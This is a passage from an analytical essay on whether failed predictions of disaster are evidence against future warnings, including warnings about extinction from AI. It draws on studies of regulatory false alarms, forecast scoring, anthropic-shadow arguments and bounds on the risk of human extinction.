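In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and break apart in sunlight. This would release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases, and they later agreed to end it almost completely. Most people have noticed no disaster since then, but they would also have noticed none if the gases had been harmless.

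Evidence from before and after the treaty separates the two possibilities. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, research aircraft flew into the thinned region and found that ozone was lowest where a chlorine compound from the predicted reaction was most abundant. After the treaty, chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked and slowly declined, and the ozone began to recover. So the damage had started before anyone acted, had the predicted cause, and eased as chlorine declined. NASA scientists later modelled a world without the treaty, in which two thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065.

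The year-2000 computer bug is a more mixed case. To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people predicted power cuts, bank failures and accidental missile launches. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and on January 1, 2000, very little went wrong.

The bug was real. A grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills in 1997 because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer with the bug miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Engineers could also make programs fail by setting a computer's clock forward.

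It is less clear that the repairs prevented a catastrophe. Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States and had few serious problems, and many small firms that made no repairs did fine too. This may be partly because they relied less on old programs or benefited from corrections that others had paid for. But if the worst predictions had been right, the least prepared countries and firms should have suffered much more than they did. The most reasonable conclusion is that the repairs prevented many expensive failures and that the warnings of civilization's collapse were a false alarm.

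A claim that a warning prevented a disaster deserves belief only if there is separate evidence of the danger, such as early damage, a tested mechanism, or worse results where people did less. The disaster's absence is not enough, because anyone whose prediction fails can make the same claim.

### How many false alarms were really false?

The 1994 book *Eco-Sanity*, by Joseph Bast and two co-authors, treated the destruction of the ozone layer as an exaggerated scare. Ozone depletion is one of 88 supposed false alarms that *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) checked for the European Environment Agency. That paper drew on an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

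Critics of precaution often argue that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. To test this, Hansen and Tickner looked for what they call regulatory false positives. A case had to meet two conditions:

- Regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Merely ordering more research did not count.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took this phrase from a scale used by climate scientists, on which it means a confidence of at least 67%.

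They searched the literature for cases that somebody had described as overreactions, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If none existed, they turned to national agencies, and then to journal articles. When reviews disagreed, they usually rejected the claim that the alarm was false, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

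They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which harmed mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Still unresolved | 32 | Brain tumours from long-term use of mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, when critics considered accidents but not waste |
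| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were all American:

- **Southern corn leaf blight.** After this fungus ruined part of the 1970 harvest, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971. The blight did return, but it did much less damage, probably because of the weather.
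- **Saccharin.** The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 it had to carry a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism was peculiar to rats.
- **Swine flu.** A new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey in 1976, and one died. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached 40 million people, some of whom the vaccine harmed, but the epidemic never came.
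- **Food irradiation.** Regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and for years approved no new uses. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food treated with moderate doses was safe.

Hansen and Tickner don't think officials were foolish in these cases. Nobody in 1977 could have known that saccharin's effect was limited to rats. Even with hindsight, they think it is far from obvious that the vaccination programme was a mistake, since much of the science of the day suggested that the flu could return and kill millions. A warning that turned out to be false may therefore still have been above the action threshold when people heeded it.

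They conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced, but their numbers support this less strongly than they appear to. Four false positives in 88 cases is under 5%, but almost any change in the method raises the share. Among the 56 cases that science had settled, it is 7%. In ordinary usage, a mistaken warning is a false alarm even if no regulator acts on it. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would raise the share of settled cases to 27%, although at least one of those alarms was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If every unresolved case also proved harmless, the share would be 53% of all 88.

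The definition also makes it harder to classify an activity as harmless than as a real risk. A harmless activity needs at least 67% confidence in its safety, while a real risk needs only a hazard and people or wildlife exposed to it. A tiny risk that was very expensive to remove therefore counts as a "real risk", even if critics were objecting to the expense. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

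Hansen and Tickner's study also cannot show how often warnings in general are false. Critics nominated all 88 cases, so the list should include few warnings that everyone now accepts, such as those about smoking and lung cancer. (The link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer does appear, because somebody had disputed it.) The list also omits false alarms that the critics never noticed. Hansen and Tickner describe false positives as few and far between compared with false negatives, which are dangers that regulators ignored. But their evidence for false negatives comes largely from an earlier volume from the same agency, and the editors of that volume had chosen only false negatives. Those editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none that they considered suitable. That is some evidence that false positives are rarer, but two hand-picked lists cannot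 provide a ratio.

The study found that nearly a third of the supposed false alarms on critics' lists were about real dangers. If a list of 100 failed warnings of extinction had the same proportion of mistakes, only 68 would remain. For the person in the earlier calculation who began with a credence of one half that such warnings are never true, the chance that the next one is true would rise from 1 in 10,404 to 1 in 4,900, which is above the 1-in-8,000 threshold. Applying the same proportion to extinction is a guess, though, because Hansen and Tickner studied only health and environmental hazards, which leave survivors who can examine the evidence.

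### Disasters with too little warning

A list of false alarms also leaves out the disasters that surprised people. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Physicists made this error about lithium within a decade of correctly calculating that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

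In other cases somebody gave a warning, but too few people heeded it. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. Oil companies sold it for cars until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to end sales. HIV, by contrast, spread among people for decades before doctors in the United States first described AIDS in 1981, so nobody could have warned of it by name during that time.

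Hansen and Tickner collect several reasons why regulators tend to miss dangers. An agency that acknowledges a hazard has to act on it, and the affected industry may accuse it of creating hysteria. People with a financial interest in a technology often assess its risks. Assessors also tend to assign zero probability to hazards they haven't identified, as the bomb's designers in effect did with the lithium.

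People make mistakes in both directions, so a critic who wants to show that warnings are usually exaggerated would need a fair sample of new technologies, including both the harmless ones that caused alarm and the harmful ones that didn't. Nobody has put together such a sample for dangers on the scale of extinction, and there may not be enough cases for one.

### Scoring a 10% warning

Mueller's joke about being "90 percent right" works because no single 10% forecast can fail outright. A long series of them can, though.

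If ten independent warnings each give an accurate 10% chance of disaster, the chance that none comes true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so ten failures in a row would be unremarkable. The chance of an unbroken run of failures first falls below 1% at 44 warnings. Anyone who still believed that such warnings deserved 10% would then have to attribute the record to a very unlikely run of luck.

As with the warnings about nuclear war, forecasts about the same hazard don't count as separate tests. If 44 researchers each correctly give AI a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036, there is a 90% chance that none of the 44 warnings comes true.

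Forecasters also don't score themselves the way Mueller imagines. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. If it does, they score 0.81 and 0.98. So if humanity is still here in 2036, people who said 10% will have scored worse than people who said 1% and will have no grounds for boasting.

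But they will not have done much worse. If someone starts out undecided between the two forecasts, one quiet decade raises her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only about 52%. Ten separate failed warnings would raise it to 72%, and 44 to more than 98%.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that even a very good record on ordinary questions, such as elections, can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers such as extinction. They imagine two forecasters answering separate sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would give 1% to an event with a chance of one in a million.

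Her minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. It affects only a share ε of the questions, and under the logarithmic score, another common method, it worsens her score on those questions by an average of about ε. Her average score over all questions is therefore worse by only about ε², or 0.0001. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that, so a judge would need on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts from each forecaster, or a hundred million, to have a 95% chance of spotting the better one. With the Brier score, the difference is smaller still, and the judge would need about a trillion.

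The number of questions needed depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, they would share most of the luck, and a similar calculation gives about 100,000 questions under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%, the number would fall to about 1,100. An organiser could conceivably collect that many questions about rare storms or factory accidents. The scores would still be weak evidence of how well the forecasters judge extinction risks, because someone who judges factory accidents well may know nothing about engineered diseases.

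Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high. But as they explain in a note, the forecaster does best by reporting the average of the probabilities she considers plausible. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 200. This is the figure needed for the threshold formula, even though it may seem too high for someone so unsure.

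### When surviving a step is evidence of safety

Some warnings fail repeatedly because the danger is still ahead. Alexander (2024), in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor tells him not to take 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but he takes it and is fine. The doctor accepts that 100 mg was safe but warns him not to go higher. The patient takes 250 mg, then 500 mg, without harm. By now he thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

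A simple model shows why the first three failures shouldn't have reassured him. Suppose the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg. The middle column of the table gives the chance that each new dose kills him, given that he survived the earlier ones. The last column gives the same chance, but assumes he began with a 50% chance that the drug was harmless at any dose.

| New dose | A lethal dose certainly exists | A lethal dose may not exist |
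|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 5% | 2.5% |
| 250 mg | 8% | 4% |
| 500 mg | 14% | 7% |
| 1,000 mg | 33% | 14% |

Once the patient has survived 500 mg, the lethal dose, if the drug is dangerous, must lie in the remaining 1,500 mg, and a third of that range is between 500 and 1,000 mg. In the last column, the doctor loses some credibility, since the chance that the drug is dangerous at any dose has fallen from 50% to 43%. But the risk of the next dose is almost six times the risk of the first, so the patient is in more danger than ever, even though he is right that the warnings have kept failing.

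If the lethal dose doesn't change, his survival is good evidence that he can take 500 mg again. It would also be some evidence about 1,000 mg if the drug made people feel ill well before it killed them, because having no symptoms would suggest he was well below a lethal dose. His survival is weakest as evidence about larger doses when the harm arrives suddenly.

Survival is also stronger evidence against a warning when the risk doesn't rise with each step. Alexander's example is Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. A fourth Republican victory is no riskier than the third. If she puts the chance at 90%, and a listener who thinks it is practically zero gives both views equal weight, his initial estimate is 45%. After three Republican victories without a dictatorship, his estimate for the next one should be 0.09%.

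If she had said 2%, he should lose trust in her much more slowly. Alexander applies this to the war in Ukraine, where some people warned that each new Western weapon might provoke Russia to use a nuclear one. Someone evenly split between a 2% risk per weapon and no risk at all should still give the 2% theory a 48.5% chance after three deliveries with no nuclear strike. It would take 109 such deliveries to bring that down to 10%. This calculation assumes that the risk is constant. If each weapon is more provocative than the last, even 109 earlier deliveries might be poor evidence about the next.

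Alexander thinks warnings about AI are like the doctor's, because each generation of systems is more powerful than the last and it would be surprising if none ever became dangerous. That assumption is safe for drugs, since even water is poisonous in large enough amounts. But people often disagree about whether a new technology could kill everyone at any level, which is a much higher bar than serious harm. Someone who only ever warns against the next step can also never be proved wrong. The doctor would be easier to take seriously if he said beforehand that he expected trouble by 2,000 mg, and admitted his mistake if the patient took that dose without harm.

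### Which past cases count?

These calculations all assume that someone has chosen the right past cases to learn from. Alexander has often met people who dismiss worries about AI by naming one earlier worry that proved unfounded. One such argument is that people were once afraid of coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too.

He tried to find a reference class for the coffee example. It can't be technologies, because the people who cite coffee also cite overpopulation and global cooling. It can't be predictions that everyone will die, because nobody predicted that of coffee. If the class is everything people have worried about, it includes tobacco and leaded petrol, where the worries were justified. Someone looking for a groundless fear will find one whether such fears are common or rare, so the example is practically no evidence that they are common. An example chosen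 at random would be slightly better evidence.

Even the coffee example is doubtful. Kings had worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did plan revolutions in them. Alexander admits that his own side has a similar habit. Worried people like to recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and that within a day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story adds little, because most people already knew that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible.

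A badly chosen reference class can produce a false alarm as easily as false comfort. In 1976, American health officials believed that a new strain of flu had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. There had been epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and some scientists inferred an 11-year cycle, with the next epidemic due in 1977. Others thought that the deadliest strains returned every 60 or 70 years, and the 1918 pandemic had been nearly 60 years earlier. These base rates came from only a handful of cases, and the direct evidence was less alarming. When researchers in England gave the 1976 strain to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and none became seriously ill.

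Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build an AI that greatly surpasses humans, or lose control of it. By contrast, astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and physics gives a fair idea of how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. We have no comparable theory for predicting how people will develop and govern a technology.

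Narayanan and Kapoor write that without past cases or a reliable theory, a probability is only a guess. They note that such guesses vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She contrasts the superforecasters' 0.38% with nine other forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, and she thinks the numbers differ so much because "we are clueless". Some of the gap comes from the questions, since the second group considered an extra century and a less extreme disaster. Véliz also believes that the superforecasters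 are probably closer to the truth, but if we are clueless, we have no way of knowing whether she is right.

This argument seriously weakens both confident alarm and the track-record objection. If nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI, Hubinger can't support his figure of more than 10% with a base rate and has to rely on reasons specific to the technology. For the same reason, failed predictions of famine and nuclear war can't serve as a reference class for extinction by AI. They are still evidence about how readily people believe in doom, but deriving a low probability for AI from them requires the kind of comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

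Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as the overlap between forecasting groups and people already worried about AI, but set aside reasons why they might underestimate it. They defend this unequal treatment by arguing that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, and that a government must be able to justify its restrictions to the people they affect. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research programme, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely.

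Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. The reader accepted this and added that the policies should also do some good if the danger is high.

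## Whether having survived is evidence of safety

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Defenders of such warnings can therefore answer the track-record objection by saying that the record would contain only failures however great the danger had been. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, even suggests that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

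### The argument from survivors

The post takes its idea from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Scientists estimate how often asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt partly by counting the traces of past events. But nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the earth within the last million years, because such an impact would have left nobody to look for it. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe for this reason.

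Ćirković and his co-authors use a simple model. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Humanity gets through the period without a catastrophe with probability 1 − P, and gets through a catastrophe with probability PQ. Among worlds that still have people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is therefore

PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

In the paper's example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 2,000 planets like ours, 1,000 would have an eruption in that time, and people would survive on only 100 of those. The other 1,000 would have no eruption and would still have people. So only 100 of the 1,100 planets that still had people, or 1 in 11, would have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

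The deadlier the event, the larger this ratio becomes. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply this mainly to natural hazards whose frequency people estimate from the earth's own past. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star from the stars nearby, so the shadow hardly affects that estimate.

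Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already made a similar argument about disasters that destroy whole planets. They thought that nearly four billion years of life on Earth didn't rule out that a typical region of space is sterilized every 10,000 years and that we have been extremely lucky. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, was the hardest case because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive.

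Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that didn't depend on our own luck. If planet-destroying disasters were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached them. The earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters come, on average, more than 2.5 billion years apart, and with 99.9% confidence that they come more than 1.1 billion years apart. This was reassuring about natural disasters and about particle colliders that repeat what cosmic rays already do, but they warned that it didn't apply to dangers such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

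### Why the two effects cancel

Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that no such correction is necessary. Thomas, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagines a man called Jack who lives on an earth threatened by supervolcanoes. Jack knows the chance that life survives an eruption, but not how often eruptions happen. In the geological record he finds that they have happened with a certain frequency and that none ended life. Ćirković and colleagues seem to think that this frequency is too low an estimate of the true rate. Thomas thinks Jack can trust the record, if it is long enough, as he would trust a long series of coin tosses.

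His argument has three steps:

1. Life has lasted a long time, which is evidence that dangerous eruptions are rare.
2. Given that life has lasted, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than the true rate would lead one to expect.
3. The two effects cancel, so the best estimate of the true rate is close to the observed one.

To illustrate this with the earlier numbers, suppose Jack's record covers 11 periods of a million years and contains one eruption, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. He compares two theories. On the first, the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11, as the record suggests. On the second, it is 1 in 2, which he would get by multiplying the observed frequency by 5.5.

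| What Jack knows | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Theory favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both facts together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. It is real, but looking only at that row leaves out the much stronger evidence in the first. Jack would also get exactly the 72 to 1 in the last row if he ignored survival and treated the eruptions as coin tosses that came up heads once in 11 tries. Once he knows how many eruptions there were, the chance that life survived them all depends only on how deadly eruptions are, so survival is no further evidence about how often they happen.

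The figure of 5.5 would be right if Jack already knew that the chance was 1 in 2 and wanted to predict what the record would show. He should then expect to find eruptions in only 1 period out of 11. In fact, he knows the record and wants to estimate the chance.

Thomas thinks people find the anthropic shadow convincing because they have the wrong comparison in mind. Suppose Sarah fishes in a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide, and catches only fish longer than six inches. This tells her almost nothing about whether the pond has smaller fish, since the net couldn't have caught them. But suppose she also knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish, even though she still couldn't have caught one. Jack is like Sarah in the second case. He is more likely to be alive so late in the earth's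 history if fatal eruptions are rare, so his being alive is evidence that they are, just as the wide holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish.

Thomas then adds a Martian called Jill, whose own planet faces no risk of extinction. She studies the earth from a distance and learns the same facts about its eruptions as Jack. If the earth had lost all its life, Jill would have seen it, so she can use the observed frequency. Their evidence differs only in that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Thomas can't see how either of them could learn anything about volcanoes from that difference, so he concludes that they should agree.

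The same objection applies to Tegmark and Bostrom, who take the existence of observers as given and use only the earth's late formation as evidence. Thomas points out that they could have used the 13.7 billion years that passed here without vacuum decay. At the same 95% level, this gives an average interval between such events of at least 4.5 billion years, so their attempt to avoid the anthropic shadow made the reassurance weaker than it needed to be.

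### An earlier version, with a blue sky

Toby Crisford made the central point before Thomas, in a forum post called *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagined a planet where catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But if they know how many catastrophes there have been, the colour of the sky gives them no reason to raise their estimate of the rate.

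The obvious reply is that people can't observe their own extinction the way they could see a green sky. Crisford answered with a thought experiment about two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at himself, pulls the trigger and survives. If survivors can learn nothing from surviving, he still has no idea which gun he is holding, so he should be equally willing to keep it or switch for a second round. But a player who plans from the start to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 0.1% chance, because he must use the dangerous gun once.

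This example persuaded Jonas Moss, who had defended the survivor's point of view in the comments. He concluded that it was incoherent to treat survival as certain when estimating a risk and then as uncertain when deciding whether to take it again, and he withdrew his original objection. The example also resembles the practical question about extinction, since people want to know the risk from a hazard so they can decide what to do about it.

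### Assumptions that could revive the shadow

Someone could still insist that our existence should be taken as given from the start and never counted as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) treats the question as unresolved in arguments about why the universe contains life. Anyone who holds this view must accept what it implies about the two guns and about predictions of doom. Suppose a preacher announces every evening that there is a 99% chance of everyone dying overnight. If survival were never evidence, his neighbours would have no more reason to doubt him on the hundredth morning than on the first evening.

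The other way to defend the anthropic shadow is to assume a universe with a vast number of inhabited planets. Some of them will survive even if the danger is great, so the existence of survivors somewhere is little evidence of safety. What a survivor can infer about the danger then depends on the reference class from which she imagines herself picked at random.

Suppose each planet has people in an early age and, if it survives, equally many in a late age. On a safe theory every planet reaches the late age, and on a dangerous theory only 1 in 100 does. If someone in the late age treats herself as a random member of that age alone, being there is no evidence for either theory, because everyone in the group lives on a planet that survived. This is the strongest form of the anthropic shadow. If she treats herself as a random member of both ages combined, living in the late age favours the safe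 theory by about 50 to 1, because half of all people live then on the safe theory and only about 1% do on the dangerous one.

An observer who watched a single planet from outside would get 100 to 1 from its survival. The missing factor of two comes from the doomsday argument, a controversial argument that humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early in its history. This argument lowers the probability of theories on which more people live. Some philosophers reject that reduction by adopting the self-indication assumption, on which a person's own existence is evidence for theories with more people. This restores the figure of 100 to 1 and removes the shadow.

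The anthropic shadow therefore depends on a very narrow reference class, and Crisford saw no principled way to define one. On real planets, "the same point in history" could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed or 100,000 years after its inhabitants learned to speak. He also objected that the shadow fails Bostrom's own standard. Bostrom had argued elsewhere that such conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of reference class.

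In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) give another reason to reject the narrow class. They argue that the choice of class doesn't change the substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, but that a class that is too small gives wrong answers. On that view, someone asking how often life dies out between the early age and the late one should include the people in the early age.

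Thomas's argument also depends on the assumption that a person in ordinary circumstances should match her degree of belief to the known chance of an event, even if the event affects how many people will ever live. Someone who reasoned as if she didn't yet know who she was could get a different answer, because learning that she was one particular person would favour theories with few people. Thomas thinks it would be odd for ordinary reasoning about coins to depend on such things, though he expects this to be controversial. His position has much more acceptable consequences than one that gives a survivor no reason to prefer the gun that didn't fire.

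### Which dangers has humanity survived?

If Thomas is right, the earlier calculations about failed warnings don't need to be corrected for the fact that survivors made them. Humanity's survival to the year 2000, for example, is still evidence against Bertrand Russell's odds. But survival is evidence only against warnings about dangers that people have faced, so a warning about a machine that nobody has built doesn't fail just because years pass.

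For natural hazards, the exposure has been very long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which is a cautious figure since the oldest known fossils may be more than 300,000 years old. If the annual rate of extinction from natural causes is μ, the probability of surviving for t years is

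e^(−μt)

With an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 10%. With a risk of 1 in 14,000, it would be about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore think the true annual risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certain to be below 1 in 14,000. If the record starts two million years ago with the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, the likely limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year. That is about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to the estimate of 1 in 10,000 that Ord uses elsewhere.

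This also explains how the base rate of extinction can be zero for humanity and almost 100% for species. A species with a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction each year will almost certainly die out eventually, but it has an 82% chance of surviving its first 200,000 years.

The paper tests for this shadow. Early humans might have needed a long time to develop the language and science to study their own past, in which case anyone able to study that past would find it long. The paper finds that this matters little if the waiting time was largely a matter of chance, because in a very dangerous world the few humans who survived to do science would mostly be those who developed it quickly, and they would look back on a short past. In the simplest model, allowing for this effect less than doubles the limits on the risk.

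The bias becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time to appear, close to the full 200,000 years. They consider that implausible, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks they could have skipped the correction, because even if science always took 200,000 years, surviving that long would be evidence that the risk was low.

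The extinction record of other species is a check that doesn't rely on our own survival. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. All of these figures are consistent with the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues place on the rate of human extinction.

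Humanity's closest call with a natural disaster may have been the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues wrote that it conceivably reduced humanity to about 1,000 people and called it perhaps the single "almost-realized existential catastrophe". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are much less sure. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse then. If humanity had survived only by extraordinary luck, we would expect more evidence of disasters that nearly wiped it out.

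These limits hold only where the risk has stayed the same or fallen. Diseases have always existed, for example, but air travel can now spread them further. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to have more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have raised the risk at least 14-fold, and perhaps 870-fold. The calculation doesn't refute a claim that the risk is that high, but it shows how large an increase its supporters need to explain.

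### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so humanity has lived with them for 81 years. If r is the annual chance that they cause extinction, and it has stayed constant, the chance of surviving for that long is (1 − r)⁸¹. To find the highest risk that the record can't rule out at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − r)⁸¹ = 0.05

Taking the 81st root of both sides gives 1 − r ≈ 0.964, so r is about 3.6%. At any higher risk, the chance of surviving until now would have been less than 1 in 20. Yet at 3.6% a year, humanity would have about a 2.5% chance of surviving another century.

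Few people believe the risk is anywhere near that high. There are good reasons to think it is lower, including the difficulty of killing everyone with any weapon, but they don't come from the 81 years of survival. The record may also be shorter than 81 years, since the first bombs were too few and too weak to threaten extinction. If the danger began around 1955, when Russell and Einstein issued their manifesto about the hydrogen bomb, the limit is 4.1%.

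The same calculation gives very different limits for other lengths of time:

| Years survived | Highest annual risk at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 million (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 670,000 |
| 200,000 (modern humans, cautious figure) | 1 in 67,000 |
| 81 (nuclear weapons) | 3.6% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 95% |

A year of use may be too short to reveal that a technology is extraordinarily dangerous, and a technology that nobody has built has no track record. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects further breakthroughs to make still more devastating weapons possible, and we can't infer an upper limit on the risk from such weapons from the two million years in which they didn't exist.

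The 81 years count strongly against extreme predictions but do little to distinguish between lower risks. Someone undecided between an annual extinction risk of 3.6% and one of 0.1% should now favour the lower figure by about 18 to 1. Humanity had a 92% chance of surviving this long if the annual risk was 0.1%, and a 99% chance if it was 0.01%, so someone undecided between those two figures should raise her confidence in the lower one only from 50% to about 52%. To favour it by 10 to 1, she would need more than 2,500 years without extinction.

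### What near misses add

When a record is this short, close calls can add information. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two superpowers were close to war for nearly two weeks. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war had been at least one in three, and perhaps as high as 50%.

People draw opposite lessons from the crisis. It might show that a peaceful record can conceal terrible risks, or that leaders back down even in the worst circumstances, so that war was less likely than it seemed. In a simple model, both lessons are partly right. Suppose k serious crises occur in N years, at most one a year, and none leads to nuclear war. Someone who starts with no idea how common crises are, or how often they turn into war, can use the same uniform priors as in the earlier calculation about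 failed warnings. She would then estimate the chance of a crisis next year as (k + 1)/(N + 2), and the chance that a crisis would lead to war as 1/(k + 2). The chance of war next year is the product of the two.

With N at 81, the estimate is 0.6% after no crises, 0.8% after one and 1.1% after ten, and it never rises above 1.2%. In this model, near misses therefore make war look more likely, but they can't quite double the estimate, because each one also makes the next crisis look less likely to end in war.

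Historians can learn more about the risk by studying how each crisis ended. If one officer's decision prevented a war, the next crisis might easily end in one, while a crisis that ended because both governments had planned carefully for it is more reassuring. Kennedy's odds were one informed person's judgement of this kind, and they may have been too high or too low. He knew how far he was willing to go, but he didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons.

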